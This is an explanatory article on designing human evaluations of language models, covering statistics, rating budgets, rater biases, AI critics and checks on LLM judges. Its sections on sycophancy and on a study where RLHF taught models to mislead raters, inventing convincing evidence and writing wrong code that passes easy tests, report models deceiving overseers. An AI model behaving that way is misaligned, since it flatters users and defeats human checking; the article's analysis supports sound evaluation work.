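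Treating related results as independent can make standard errors much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The simple standard error was 0.44 points, but allowing for questions that shared a passage raised it to 1.34. To account for this kind of dependence, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. It cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The team should also keep near-duplicate prompts together when it resamples.

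Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. A pairwise vote already does this. With absolute ratings, the evaluator has to subtract model A's score from model B's on each prompt and average the differences. Suppose each model's average rating has a standard error of 0.10, and their scores on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the two averages as unrelated gives the difference between them a standard error of 0.14. Averaging the per-prompt differences lowers it to 0.10, which halves the variance without collecting more ratings. In Miller's example with the same correlation, the variance falls by a third, but the paper's formula gives a half.

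A mixed-effects model estimates the average preference and the variation around it together:

log odds that a rater chooses B = overall preference + prompt effect + rater effect

The software estimates the overall preference and how much the prompt and rater effects vary. The main advantage over resampling is that the team can add terms for the position of B's response or the type of prompt. The overall preference describes a typical rater on a typical prompt, so the team has to average the predictions over prompts and raters to get a win rate.

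If every prompt has only one vote, neither method can separate prompt variance from residual variance, though the interval for the win rate is still valid. This weakens Lee's argument that a curated set of prompts makes small differences between models easier to detect. Lee found 1.5 times as much variation between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions. But nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote for a given pair of models, so the Arena figure of 0.102 for variation between prompts also includes disagreement between raters.

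### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

If every vote costs the same, one rating per prompt gives the most precise win rate. For a fixed number of votes, using more prompts reduces the part of the variance due to differences between prompts and leaves the residual part unchanged. Yet several recent studies recommend ten or even a hundred ratings per item.

The best evidence for rating more items comes from translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. Three translators judged each of 181 documents, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. Their measure, Stable Ranking Probability, is the chance that a second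 study preserves the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

Riley and colleagues found that, for the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater helped even more, roughly doubling stability for English-German compared with assigning translations freely. They tested only one rating against two, and their raters were experts, so they warn that other tasks may differ.

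Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached a different answer for some measures. They simulated ratings based on seven real datasets, including one of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity. Simulated model A reproduced the human ratings as well as possible, while model B was a slightly distorted version. They then checked how easily different measures detected that A was better.

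When the metric was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean on each item, adding ratings per item helped, in some cases up to 100. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 raters. When the metric was the number of items on which model A was closer than model B to the human ratings, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". They looked for the smallest number of votes that gave a significant result, and the best way to divide those votes between items and ratings per item. The table shows their results for two measures: how often a model matches the label most raters chose, and how closely it matches the full spread of labels.

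| Data behind the simulation | Matching the most common label | Matching the spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 items × 1 rating | 8 items × 120 ratings |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 × 1 | 6 × 80 |
| D3code, offensive texts | 1,250 × 2 | 7 × 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 × 1 | 6 × 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 5 × 100 | 1 × 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research (Korn and Welty, 2026), says that one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This is too broad as general advice, because one or two ratings were best for matching the most common label in four of the five cases above.

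The results for the spread of labels also show the limits of the simulation. Nobody should choose a chat model on the basis of one conversation, or even six. The simulated model B is a copy of A with random errors added, so a few items are enough to tell them apart. A real model B might write better letters and worse code, and the team would need many prompts to discover this. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of ratings for the spread fell to between one and eight. They also hadn't checked their recommendations on newly collected data.

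The studies disagree mainly because they estimate different things. Suppose 60% of users would prefer B's response to a certain prompt. An estimate of that share from a single vote is either 0% or 100%. The typical error is 15 points with 10 votes and 5 points with 100. In a win rate over many prompts, errors in favor of A and errors in favor of B cancel out. They don't cancel out in an average distance from the human ratings, which ignores direction, so the only way to reduce them is to collect more ratings on each item. A team therefore needs more prompts to learn which model people prefer overall, but more ratings of each response to learn how divided people are over particular responses.

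The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* treated ratings of different items as independent, even though the same person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption by resampling real ratings that were linked to individual raters. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the smallest adequate budget from 500 to 2,500 votes for matching the most common label, and from 500 to 1,000 for the average distance from the human ratings. For the distance measure, the best number of ratings per item also rose, from 9 to 20.

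They found something similar in DICES, where every rater had judged all 350 conversations. For one measure of distance, the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 when they kept the same raters across conversations. When the difference between the models was smaller, 25,000 votes were enough to detect it from the most common labels if they drew new raters for each conversation, but 50,000 weren't enough if they kept the same raters.

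This is good evidence for using more raters, but it doesn't show that each item needs more ratings. In the DICES simulation, every rater judges every item, so adding raters also adds ratings per item. The team can instead split 1,200 prompts among 100 people, 12 each, to get both many raters and many prompts.

### Repeated looks, several criteria and the decision rule

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the team checks the result after every 200 votes and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With one check, it would wrongly declare a winner 5% of the time. With five checks, it would do so about 14% of the time, because a random lead could pass the threshold at any of them. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of votes in advance and test once. To be able to stop early, the team can require a lead of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 at each of the five checks, which keeps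 the overall error rate at 5%.

*Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) simulates a more cautious approach, which counts one model as better once an error bound excludes a 50% win rate with 99.9% probability. The bound makes few assumptions but requires many votes, about 1,400 at a measured win rate of 55%.

Testing many criteria causes a similar problem. With a significance threshold of 0.05, two equal models compared on ten unrelated criteria have a 40% chance of showing a significant difference on at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 10, the next with 0.05 / 9, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library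 for applying established statistical methods to language model comparisons.

The right correction for multiple tests depends on how the team will decide whether to switch to model B. If it would switch when B wins on any one of ten criteria, it needs a correction. If B has to pass every test, adding tests makes a wrong switch less likely but rejecting a good model more likely. With three independent tests at 80% power each, a model that should pass all three does so only about 51% of the time.

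Two of the team's conditions require B to be no worse than A. No sample can prove that exactly, so the team has to choose the largest loss it would accept. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a tiny evaluation would nearly always produce one. Before looking at the data, *A Calibrated Instrument* likewise sets the limits within which it treats two results as equivalent.

The team could write this rule before the first vote:

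- Switch to B if the whole 95% interval for its win rate is above 50%, with ties as half-wins.
- B must also complete requests no more than 5 points less often than A, and rely on mistakes no more than 5 points more often. In both cases, the whole 95% interval must be within the limit.
- Test once, after all the votes are in, and resample by prompt and rater.
- If any condition fails or remains uncertain, keep A.

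### A budget for the choice between A and B

The team's original plan called for 12 raters to judge 200 prompts, with three ratings per prompt. If the rater part of the variance is 0.01, as estimated above, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 68%. Treating the 600 votes as independent would have given an interval of 56% to 64%.

The next table shows what other plans could detect. It assumes 70% agreement and a true win rate near 55%, which gives a prompt part of 0.0975, a rater part of 0.01 and a residual part of 0.14.

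| Prompts × ratings | Raters | Standard error | Win rate detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 3 | 12 | 3.9 points | 61% |
| 600 × 1 | 12 | 3.5 points | 60% |
| 200 × 3 | 60 | 3.0 points | 58% |
| 600 × 1 | 60 | 2.4 points | 57% |
| 800 × 2 | 100 | 1.8 points | 55% |

Suppose the team would switch for a win rate of 55%. It chooses two ratings per prompt because prompts have a cost of their own. If 40% of them need a fact note that takes a specialist 15 minutes, the average prompt costs 6 minutes before anyone votes, and each vote takes 3. The cheapest number of ratings per prompt is

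K = sqrt((cost of a prompt / cost of a vote) × (residual part / prompt part))

This gives sqrt(2 × 0.14 / 0.0975), or about 1.7. The exact number of ratings per prompt matters little. With 100 raters, reaching 80% power takes about 163 hours with one rating, 153 with two and 165 with three.

Ordinary users choose the response that leaves less to do, while trained raters answer the yes/no questions. The full budget is as follows:

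| Work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fact notes | 320 notes, 15 minutes each | 80 |
| Choosing the response that leaves less to do | 800 prompts × 2 users, 3 minutes each | 80 |
| Testing the users' understanding | 100 users, 15 minutes each | 25 |
| Answering the yes/no questions | 800 prompts × 2 trained raters, 4 minutes each | 107 |
| Calibrating the trained raters | 12 raters, 3 hours each | 36 |
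| Adjudicating disputed yes/no answers | 240 disputes, 10 minutes each | 40 |
| Judging whether the manner bothers users | 30 prompts × 20 users, 2 minutes each | 20 |
| Total | | 388 |

The last task uses many ratings on few prompts because the team wants to know how divided users are. With twenty votes, the team can tell a habit that annoys one user in ten from one that annoys half.

The yes/no questions cover all 800 prompts because B has to pass every condition. Suppose the two models get different answers to a yes/no question on 12% of prompts. If B is truly equal to A, it would stay within the 5-point limit 82% of the time with 400 prompts and 98% of the time with 800. If B's true win rate is 55%, its chance of passing all three conditions rises from about 54% to 78%. If B relies on mistakes 9 points more often than A, as the sample the team read suggested, the interval for that difference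 would be about 7 to 11 points, so B would fail whatever its win rate.

If 388 hours is too much, the team can still improve on its original plan by dividing 600 prompts among 60 users and collecting one rating per prompt. This takes the same number of votes but requires more fact notes and recruiting more users. With this plan, the team would often fail to detect a true win rate of 55%.

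## What raters misjudge, and what helps

More votes make a win rate more precise, but they don't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as believing an answer because it sounds confident.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined which faults a single quality score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group answered yes/no questions about ten types of error, so that looking for errors couldn't influence the quality scores.

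The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and changes to information from the prompt lowered it much less. Raters may not have minded factual errors, or they may have missed them, since the workers who marked errors also missed many.

To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though an off-topic response can be accurate and the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have assumed that a response with one obvious fault had others.

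For another 1,500 responses, hidden instructions made the models write in different styles. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals:

| Style | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

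The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The paper calls the researchers' labels "expert", but the researchers wrote the paper themselves and acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. They also checked only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to about two responses. The gap between the researchers and the crowd workers is much larger and harder to dismiss.

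Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Good responses may simply sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that raters rewarded confidence. The correlation for complex language was 0.53, but this is limited evidence that raters prefer it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues later exaggerated features such as jargon, people on average slightly preferred the versions without the exaggeration.

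### Length and formatting

A longer response can cover more points, and it looks as if more work went into it. A rater in a hurry may take its headings and bullet points as signs of thoroughness without reading the text under them. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until responses became repetitive.

It is hard to say how much of raters' preference for longer, formatted responses is bias. In the BLEUBERI study, always picking the longer response matched users' votes more often than chance, but longer responses are often better. Formatting can be useful too, as numbered steps are for someone following a recipe. Raters also don't all share these preferences, since length and formatting were among the most common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

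The team choosing between models A and B can start by looking at pairs with similar lengths. Suppose B wins 60% of all comparisons but only 51% of those where the lengths differ by less than 10%. Much of B's lead then comes from pairs with larger differences in length, but the extra text may be useful, such as a sentence telling the tenant that the deposit isn't due for 30 days. Prompt type could also explain some of the difference, because the pairs with similar lengths may come from different kinds of prompts than the rest.

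A more direct test uses only B's responses. An editor shortens 200 of them without removing anything the user needs, and raters compare each original with its shortened version. If raters choose the original 60% of the time, they are rewarding padding. None of the studies here tested whether matching lengths makes ratings more accurate, so the team should use this test to diagnose a bias and still report the original win rate. Public rankings often adjust for length and formatting statistically instead.

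### Flattery and agreement

People like hearing that they are right, and a rater who shares the user's opinion may take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used the labels to predict which response people had chosen.

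Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether a response would win. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore also considered whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. A language model did the grading and matched the majority of three human labelers on 92% of test items.

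The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Their breakdown only partly supports the claim about where it is concentrated. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points for correct factual claims but 23.4 points for wrong claims about moral or personal matters. In Community Alignment, the gap for wrong claims of this kind was -2.3 points. The size of the bias seems to depend on the raters and their instructions.

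Experiments in which people talk to the models themselves show a similar mix:

- In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model. 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.
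- In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell once they became sycophantic.
- Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) distrusted a model that always agreed, and one compared it to a "yes man".

Naveed and Fain (2026) help reconcile these results in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day workweek with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the default. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default,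 which already agreed with users a lot.

In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing the models toward wrong answers. The accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. The people in the study discussed matters of opinion and never saw those failures, so they didn't knowingly prefer a less accurate model. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the models' tone as well as how much they agreed, so the low ratings may reflect bluntness.

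This means model B could lose votes for correcting users more often than A, but won't necessarily gain votes by flattering them more. To separate the effect of tone from that of agreement, the team can write four responses to each of 50 prompts in which the user is mistaken. Two correct the user and two go along with the mistake, with one warm and one blunt version of each. If raters prefer a warm correction to blunt agreement, the team can keep B's corrections and work on its tone. Including raters who didn't write the prompts also helps, because they have less reason to enjoy the flattery than the users whose thumbs-up clicks misled OpenAI about the GPT-4o update.

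### Fluent errors beyond the rater's knowledge

A rater who can't check a claim has to go by how it sounds. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions, pairing a response that corrected the user with one that agreed. To make the agreeing response as convincing as possible, they had a reward model choose it from 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The workers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment mainly tests whether raters can tell truth from a persuasive falsehood and is weaker evidence about flattery.

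In ordinary use, a model's convincing falsehoods come from training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can unintentionally make a model's errors harder to catch. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training a chat model on a reward model's scores.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Raters didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

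The researchers trained the reading model using either earlier human judgments of such arguments or votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that a rater accepts as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | False acceptances before training | After training |
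|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. The raters hadn't put in less effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

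After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied on tests, but some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

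The experiment supports Hosking and colleagues' main finding with answers that don't depend on the authors' judgment. But its setup has several weaknesses, many of which Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Even before training, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result may not hold for people who have read the passage.

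The programming reward is another weak point, because it directly favored programs that pass easy tests, whether or not they work. The researchers chose it after seeing raters in a pilot write an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was a reasonable stand-in for raters' judgments, since it correlated with them at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters, but the programming training used no human ratings.

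The bonuses also encouraged false confidence. A programming rater who had no idea could earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, but only $2 by admitting uncertainty. This makes the confidence figures unreliable, but it can't easily explain the rise in false acceptances, since the same bonuses applied before and after training. Only ten people judged the programs, and the researchers reweighted their results after initially focusing on a different set of questions.

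Finally, the models had 7 billion parameters and were weak even for 2024. A stronger model might become both more accurate and more persuasive. The study is good evidence that training on hurried judgments can make errors harder to catch, but it can't show how large the effect is in current models. If model B's win rate rises after training on ratings, the team still needs to check the model's accuracy independently.

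### Fact checks, sources, time and specialists

Asking about facts in a separate question isn't enough to make raters catch errors. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 20.3% of normal responses, but their crowd workers reported them in 4.3%, despite having a separate question about facts and instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The workers earned 60 pence per pair of responses, at a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking both responses for every type of error.

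The team's fact notes are a better solution. To keep a response's confident wording from influencing the fact-checker who researches the notes, a colleague can first rewrite the claims as plain sentences, such as "The landlord must return the deposit within 14 days." The fact-checker then looks up each sentence without seeing the response.

Having some people check errors and others judge overall quality also helps. Hosking and colleagues found that workers who had just marked errors gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely. Those scores might be better, but they are less like the reactions of ordinary users, who don't check for errors systematically before forming an opinion. The team's plan already gives the two jobs to different people, so it provides both kinds of judgment.

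More time should help raters when the answer is available. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who had no time limit. But those people didn't have to resist a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, so their success doesn't show how much extra time would have helped the raters.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, show that raters may miss errors even when they have a lot of time. OpenAI's contractors reviewed Python code in which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and read manuals, and took about 50 minutes per item, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did.

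The researchers think the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews. Many also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to spot. So the team should match specialists to the claim and not just to the field, because an experienced programmer may know nothing about a certain database, and a tax adviser may not know another country's deadlines. A checklist of what to inspect could help with the short reviews, though McAleese and colleagues didn't test one.

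None of these studies gave the same raters more time with the same responses, so the team should run a small trial before paying for longer sessions. It can randomly give raters 5 minutes for some responses and 20 for others, put known errors in both sets, and compare how many they find.

### AI critiques and suggestions

An AI critique points out possible faults in a response before the rater judges it. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

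Critic models can also report bugs that don't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Reviewers who started with CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so they could easily miss a bug that CriticGPT had missed.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows the danger of such help on questions without a clear answer. Some of its 410 crowd workers saw a language model's suggested labels for each quote. For the quotes about vaccination, a majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster.

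Because workers had moved toward GPT-4's labels, GPT-4 also appeared much better at the task. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against the assisted workers' labels, even though GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. Agreement between workers also became misleading. All five workers chose the same suggested label 8% of the time without help, and 38% when the page highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance.

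Some suggestions may have taught workers to apply the labels better. The workers failed the check questions no more often than before, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. But without independent correct answers, the study can't show whether the assisted labels were better.

The two studies are fairly compatible. A reviewer can test a claimed bug, but there is no similar test for whether a quote shows someone "basing decisions on data", a label that a majority applied to 4 quotes without help and 19 with it. The type of question may not explain the whole difference, though, because the code reviewers were also more experienced and the studies measured different things.

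The team can therefore show raters critiques when they answer the yes/no question about factual mistakes, but not when they choose the better response. The critic shouldn't come from the same model family as A or B, in case it favors that family's style, and each comment should quote the faulty words and link to a source. Raters should answer once before they see the critique and again afterwards, and the team should save both answers so that someone can check whether the changes were right. Neither study tested this procedure, so the team should also hide the critiques for a random half of the items and compare the results.

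### Planted errors

To find out how many errors its raters miss, the team can plant some. It takes responses that a specialist has confirmed are correct, changes one fact in each, and mixes them into the normal work. Suppose raters catch 60% of the planted errors, never flag a correct response, and report errors in 12% of the ordinary responses. Since they report only 60% of the responses with errors, the estimated true rate is

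0.12 / 0.60 = 20%

If raters do flag some correct responses, the calculation has to remove those false alarms:

true rate = (reported rate - false alarm rate) / (detection rate - false alarm rate)

The same 12% can mean very different things:

| Situation | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| Raters catch 60% of errors, with no false alarms | 20% |
| Raters catch 60%, but also flag 5% of correct responses | 13% |
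| Raters catch 80% of natural errors, with no false alarms | 15% |
| Raters catch 30% of natural errors, with no false alarms | 40% |

As the last two rows show, the estimate is wrong if planted errors are easier or harder to catch than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues' planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in their other test set. This was partly deliberate, because contractors checked that an AI critic sometimes missed the bugs they inserted. The natural bugs were also probably easier than average, because a rater had already caught them. A team that wants an estimate should plant errors like those its specialists have found in real responses, without selecting the hardest.

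An evaluation should also measure how often raters catch errors separately for each model. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters caught about 70% of the model's wrong programs before its training and 52% after. If 20% of the programs were wrong both times and there were no false alarms, raters would report errors in 14% before training and 10% after, so the trained model would look more accurate when it wasn't. Planting the same simple mistakes in both models' responses might not reveal this difference in detection, because the trained model's own errors were better hidden.

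A small sample of planted errors adds uncertainty. If raters catch 30 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for detection runs from about 46% to 74%. Even if the 12% were exact, the true rate could be from 16% to 26%. Detection may also rise if raters realize that the team is planting errors and search harder than usual. The team should keep the altered responses out of the win rate and delete them afterwards, so that nobody later mistakes them for real answers.

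Planted errors can't cover mistakes that nobody thought to plant. To find those, a specialist has to check a random sample of ordinary responses in full. This also shows how many natural errors the raters catch, but it is slow. If 20% of responses contain an error, the specialist has to check about 250 to find 50 that do.

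## Using human ratings to check and correct LLM judges

People can check an LLM judge by rating a random sample of the items it has judged. Suppose a team wants to compare models A and B on 5,000 prompts. At three minutes per comparison, people would need 250 hours to do all of them, but only 15 hours to do 300. If the judge's verdicts mostly match people's ratings on the sample, or if its errors are small enough to correct, the team can use it for the rest.

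### Rating a sample blind

The team first fixes the judge's version, instructions and settings. It draws 300 extra prompts at random from the same traffic as the 5,000, and the judge compares the two models' responses to all of them. Raters then compare the responses to the 300 prompts using the usual guideline, without seeing the judge's choices. Seeing them could sway the raters, as it did in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, and make the judge look better than it is.

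An invented result shows why the team should compare the choices separately for each type of prompt:

| Prompts | Number | The judge chose B | People chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 240 | 144 (60%) | 138 (57.5%) |
| Coding | 60 | 39 (65%) | 24 (40%) |
| All | 300 | 183 (61%) | 162 (54%) |

On writing prompts, the judge's results are close to those of human raters. On coding prompts, it picks B more often while people pick A more often, so the team shouldn't use it to choose a coding assistant. If coding grew from a fifth of the traffic to half, the judge would overstate B's win rate by about 14 points instead of 7.

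The judge also needs to be compared with human raters on each criterion separately. Suppose raters find a factual mistake in 30 of 300 responses, and the judge flags 10 of those 30 plus 2 responses with no mistake. The judge and the raters agree on 93% of the responses, although the judge missed two-thirds of the mistakes.

The results apply only to this judge and these two models. The team should repeat the check when it edits the judge's instructions, when the developer updates the judge, or when it adds a model C that writes in a different style. GDPval's automatic grader, for instance, agreed less with experts about some models' work than about others'.

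### Separate labels for tuning and testing

Most teams adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees better with human labels. If they report its agreement on those same labels, they will overstate its quality. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the instructions on 100 pairs, and every version would agree with people 70% of the time in the long run. Some versions will score higher than others by luck. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 79% on average, but only 70% on new pairs. Real versions share many errors, so the drop is usually smaller.

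To avoid this, the team can use 100 labeled pairs to adjust the instructions and choose examples for them, and keep the 300 for a single final test. If the judge fails that test and the team changes it in response, the next test needs new pairs.

Even testing on new labels from the same dataset can overstate how well an automatic measure will predict human ratings of other conversations. Subasic and colleagues trained programs to predict human ratings of chat replies from word overlap, other similarity measures and LLM judges' scores. The best program, a random forest (a large set of decision trees), had a correlation of 0.63 with people's content ratings on unseen data from the same dataset, but only 0.23 and 0.32 on conversations from two other sources. The correlation for a simple linear formula fell much less, from 0.59 to 0.50 and 0.58.

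### Comparing the judge with individual raters

Researchers often report the percentage of cases in which an LLM judge matches the majority vote of human raters. That figure is hard to interpret, because people don't always match the majority either. In the team's original evaluation, all three raters agreed on 110 prompts and split 2-1 on the other 90. On average, each rater matched the majority on (110 + 60) / 200, or 85%, of prompts, partly because the majority included their own vote. Any two raters agreed with each other on an average of 70% of prompts.

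Suppose the judge matches the majority on 100 of the 110 unanimous prompts and 50 of the 90 split ones. That is 75% overall, compared with 85% for the average rater. When the team compares the judge with each rater's vote separately, agreement is (100 + 50 × 2/3 + 40 × 1/3) / 200, or 73%, which is slightly higher than the raters' 70% agreement with each other.

The agreement rate also doesn't show which model the judge's errors favor. Suppose people and the judge differ on 75 of the 300 sampled pairs. In 48 of those, the judge chose B and people chose A, and in the other 27 it was the reverse. The judge therefore gives B 21 extra wins, which raises B's win rate by 7 percentage points. If the split had been 38 to 37, agreement would still have been 75%, but the judge's win rate for B would have been almost the same as the human one.

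### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with individual raters into a yes/no decision. The test needs at least three raters, and the researchers suggest 50 to 100 items. For questions with fixed answers, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees with more of the remaining raters. If they do equally well, the item counts for both.
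3. Calculate the share of items that count for the judge and the share that count for the omitted rater.
4. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because people cost more: 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what is left.
5. Do this for every rater, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

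Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge does better on 18, the omitted rater does better on 22, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 78% and the rater's is 82%. If the rater is an expert, the allowance is 20 points, so the judge has to beat 62%, and it does (p is about 0.007). If the rater is a crowd worker, the allowance is 10 points, so the judge has to beat 72%, and its margin could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17). These results would therefore justify replacing the expert but not the crowd worker. The allowance reflects the rater's cost, so a team that needs an expert's accuracy should use a smaller one.

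Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed. None passed on the tenth, in which experts compared pairs of conversations with chatbots. That task is the most like the team's, but the dataset had only about two raters per item, which makes passing harder. Results also varied by criterion. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on color but did poorly on shape.

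The test requires the same people to rate every item, which the team's 12 raters don't do. *AltRA-Test* removes that requirement. A program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and swaps one for the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. By default, disagreement may rise by up to 10%. If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so alpha may fall to 0.34. The judge passes if the drop stays within the limit in at least 95% of the resamples.

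The researchers also ran the test on photographs with known labels, to see whether judges that pass are accurate. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompting technique that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Results with current judges are mixed. Judges instructed to reason step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge used whichever prompting technique worked best, but choosing the technique on the test items inflates that figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one technique, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17. About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass.

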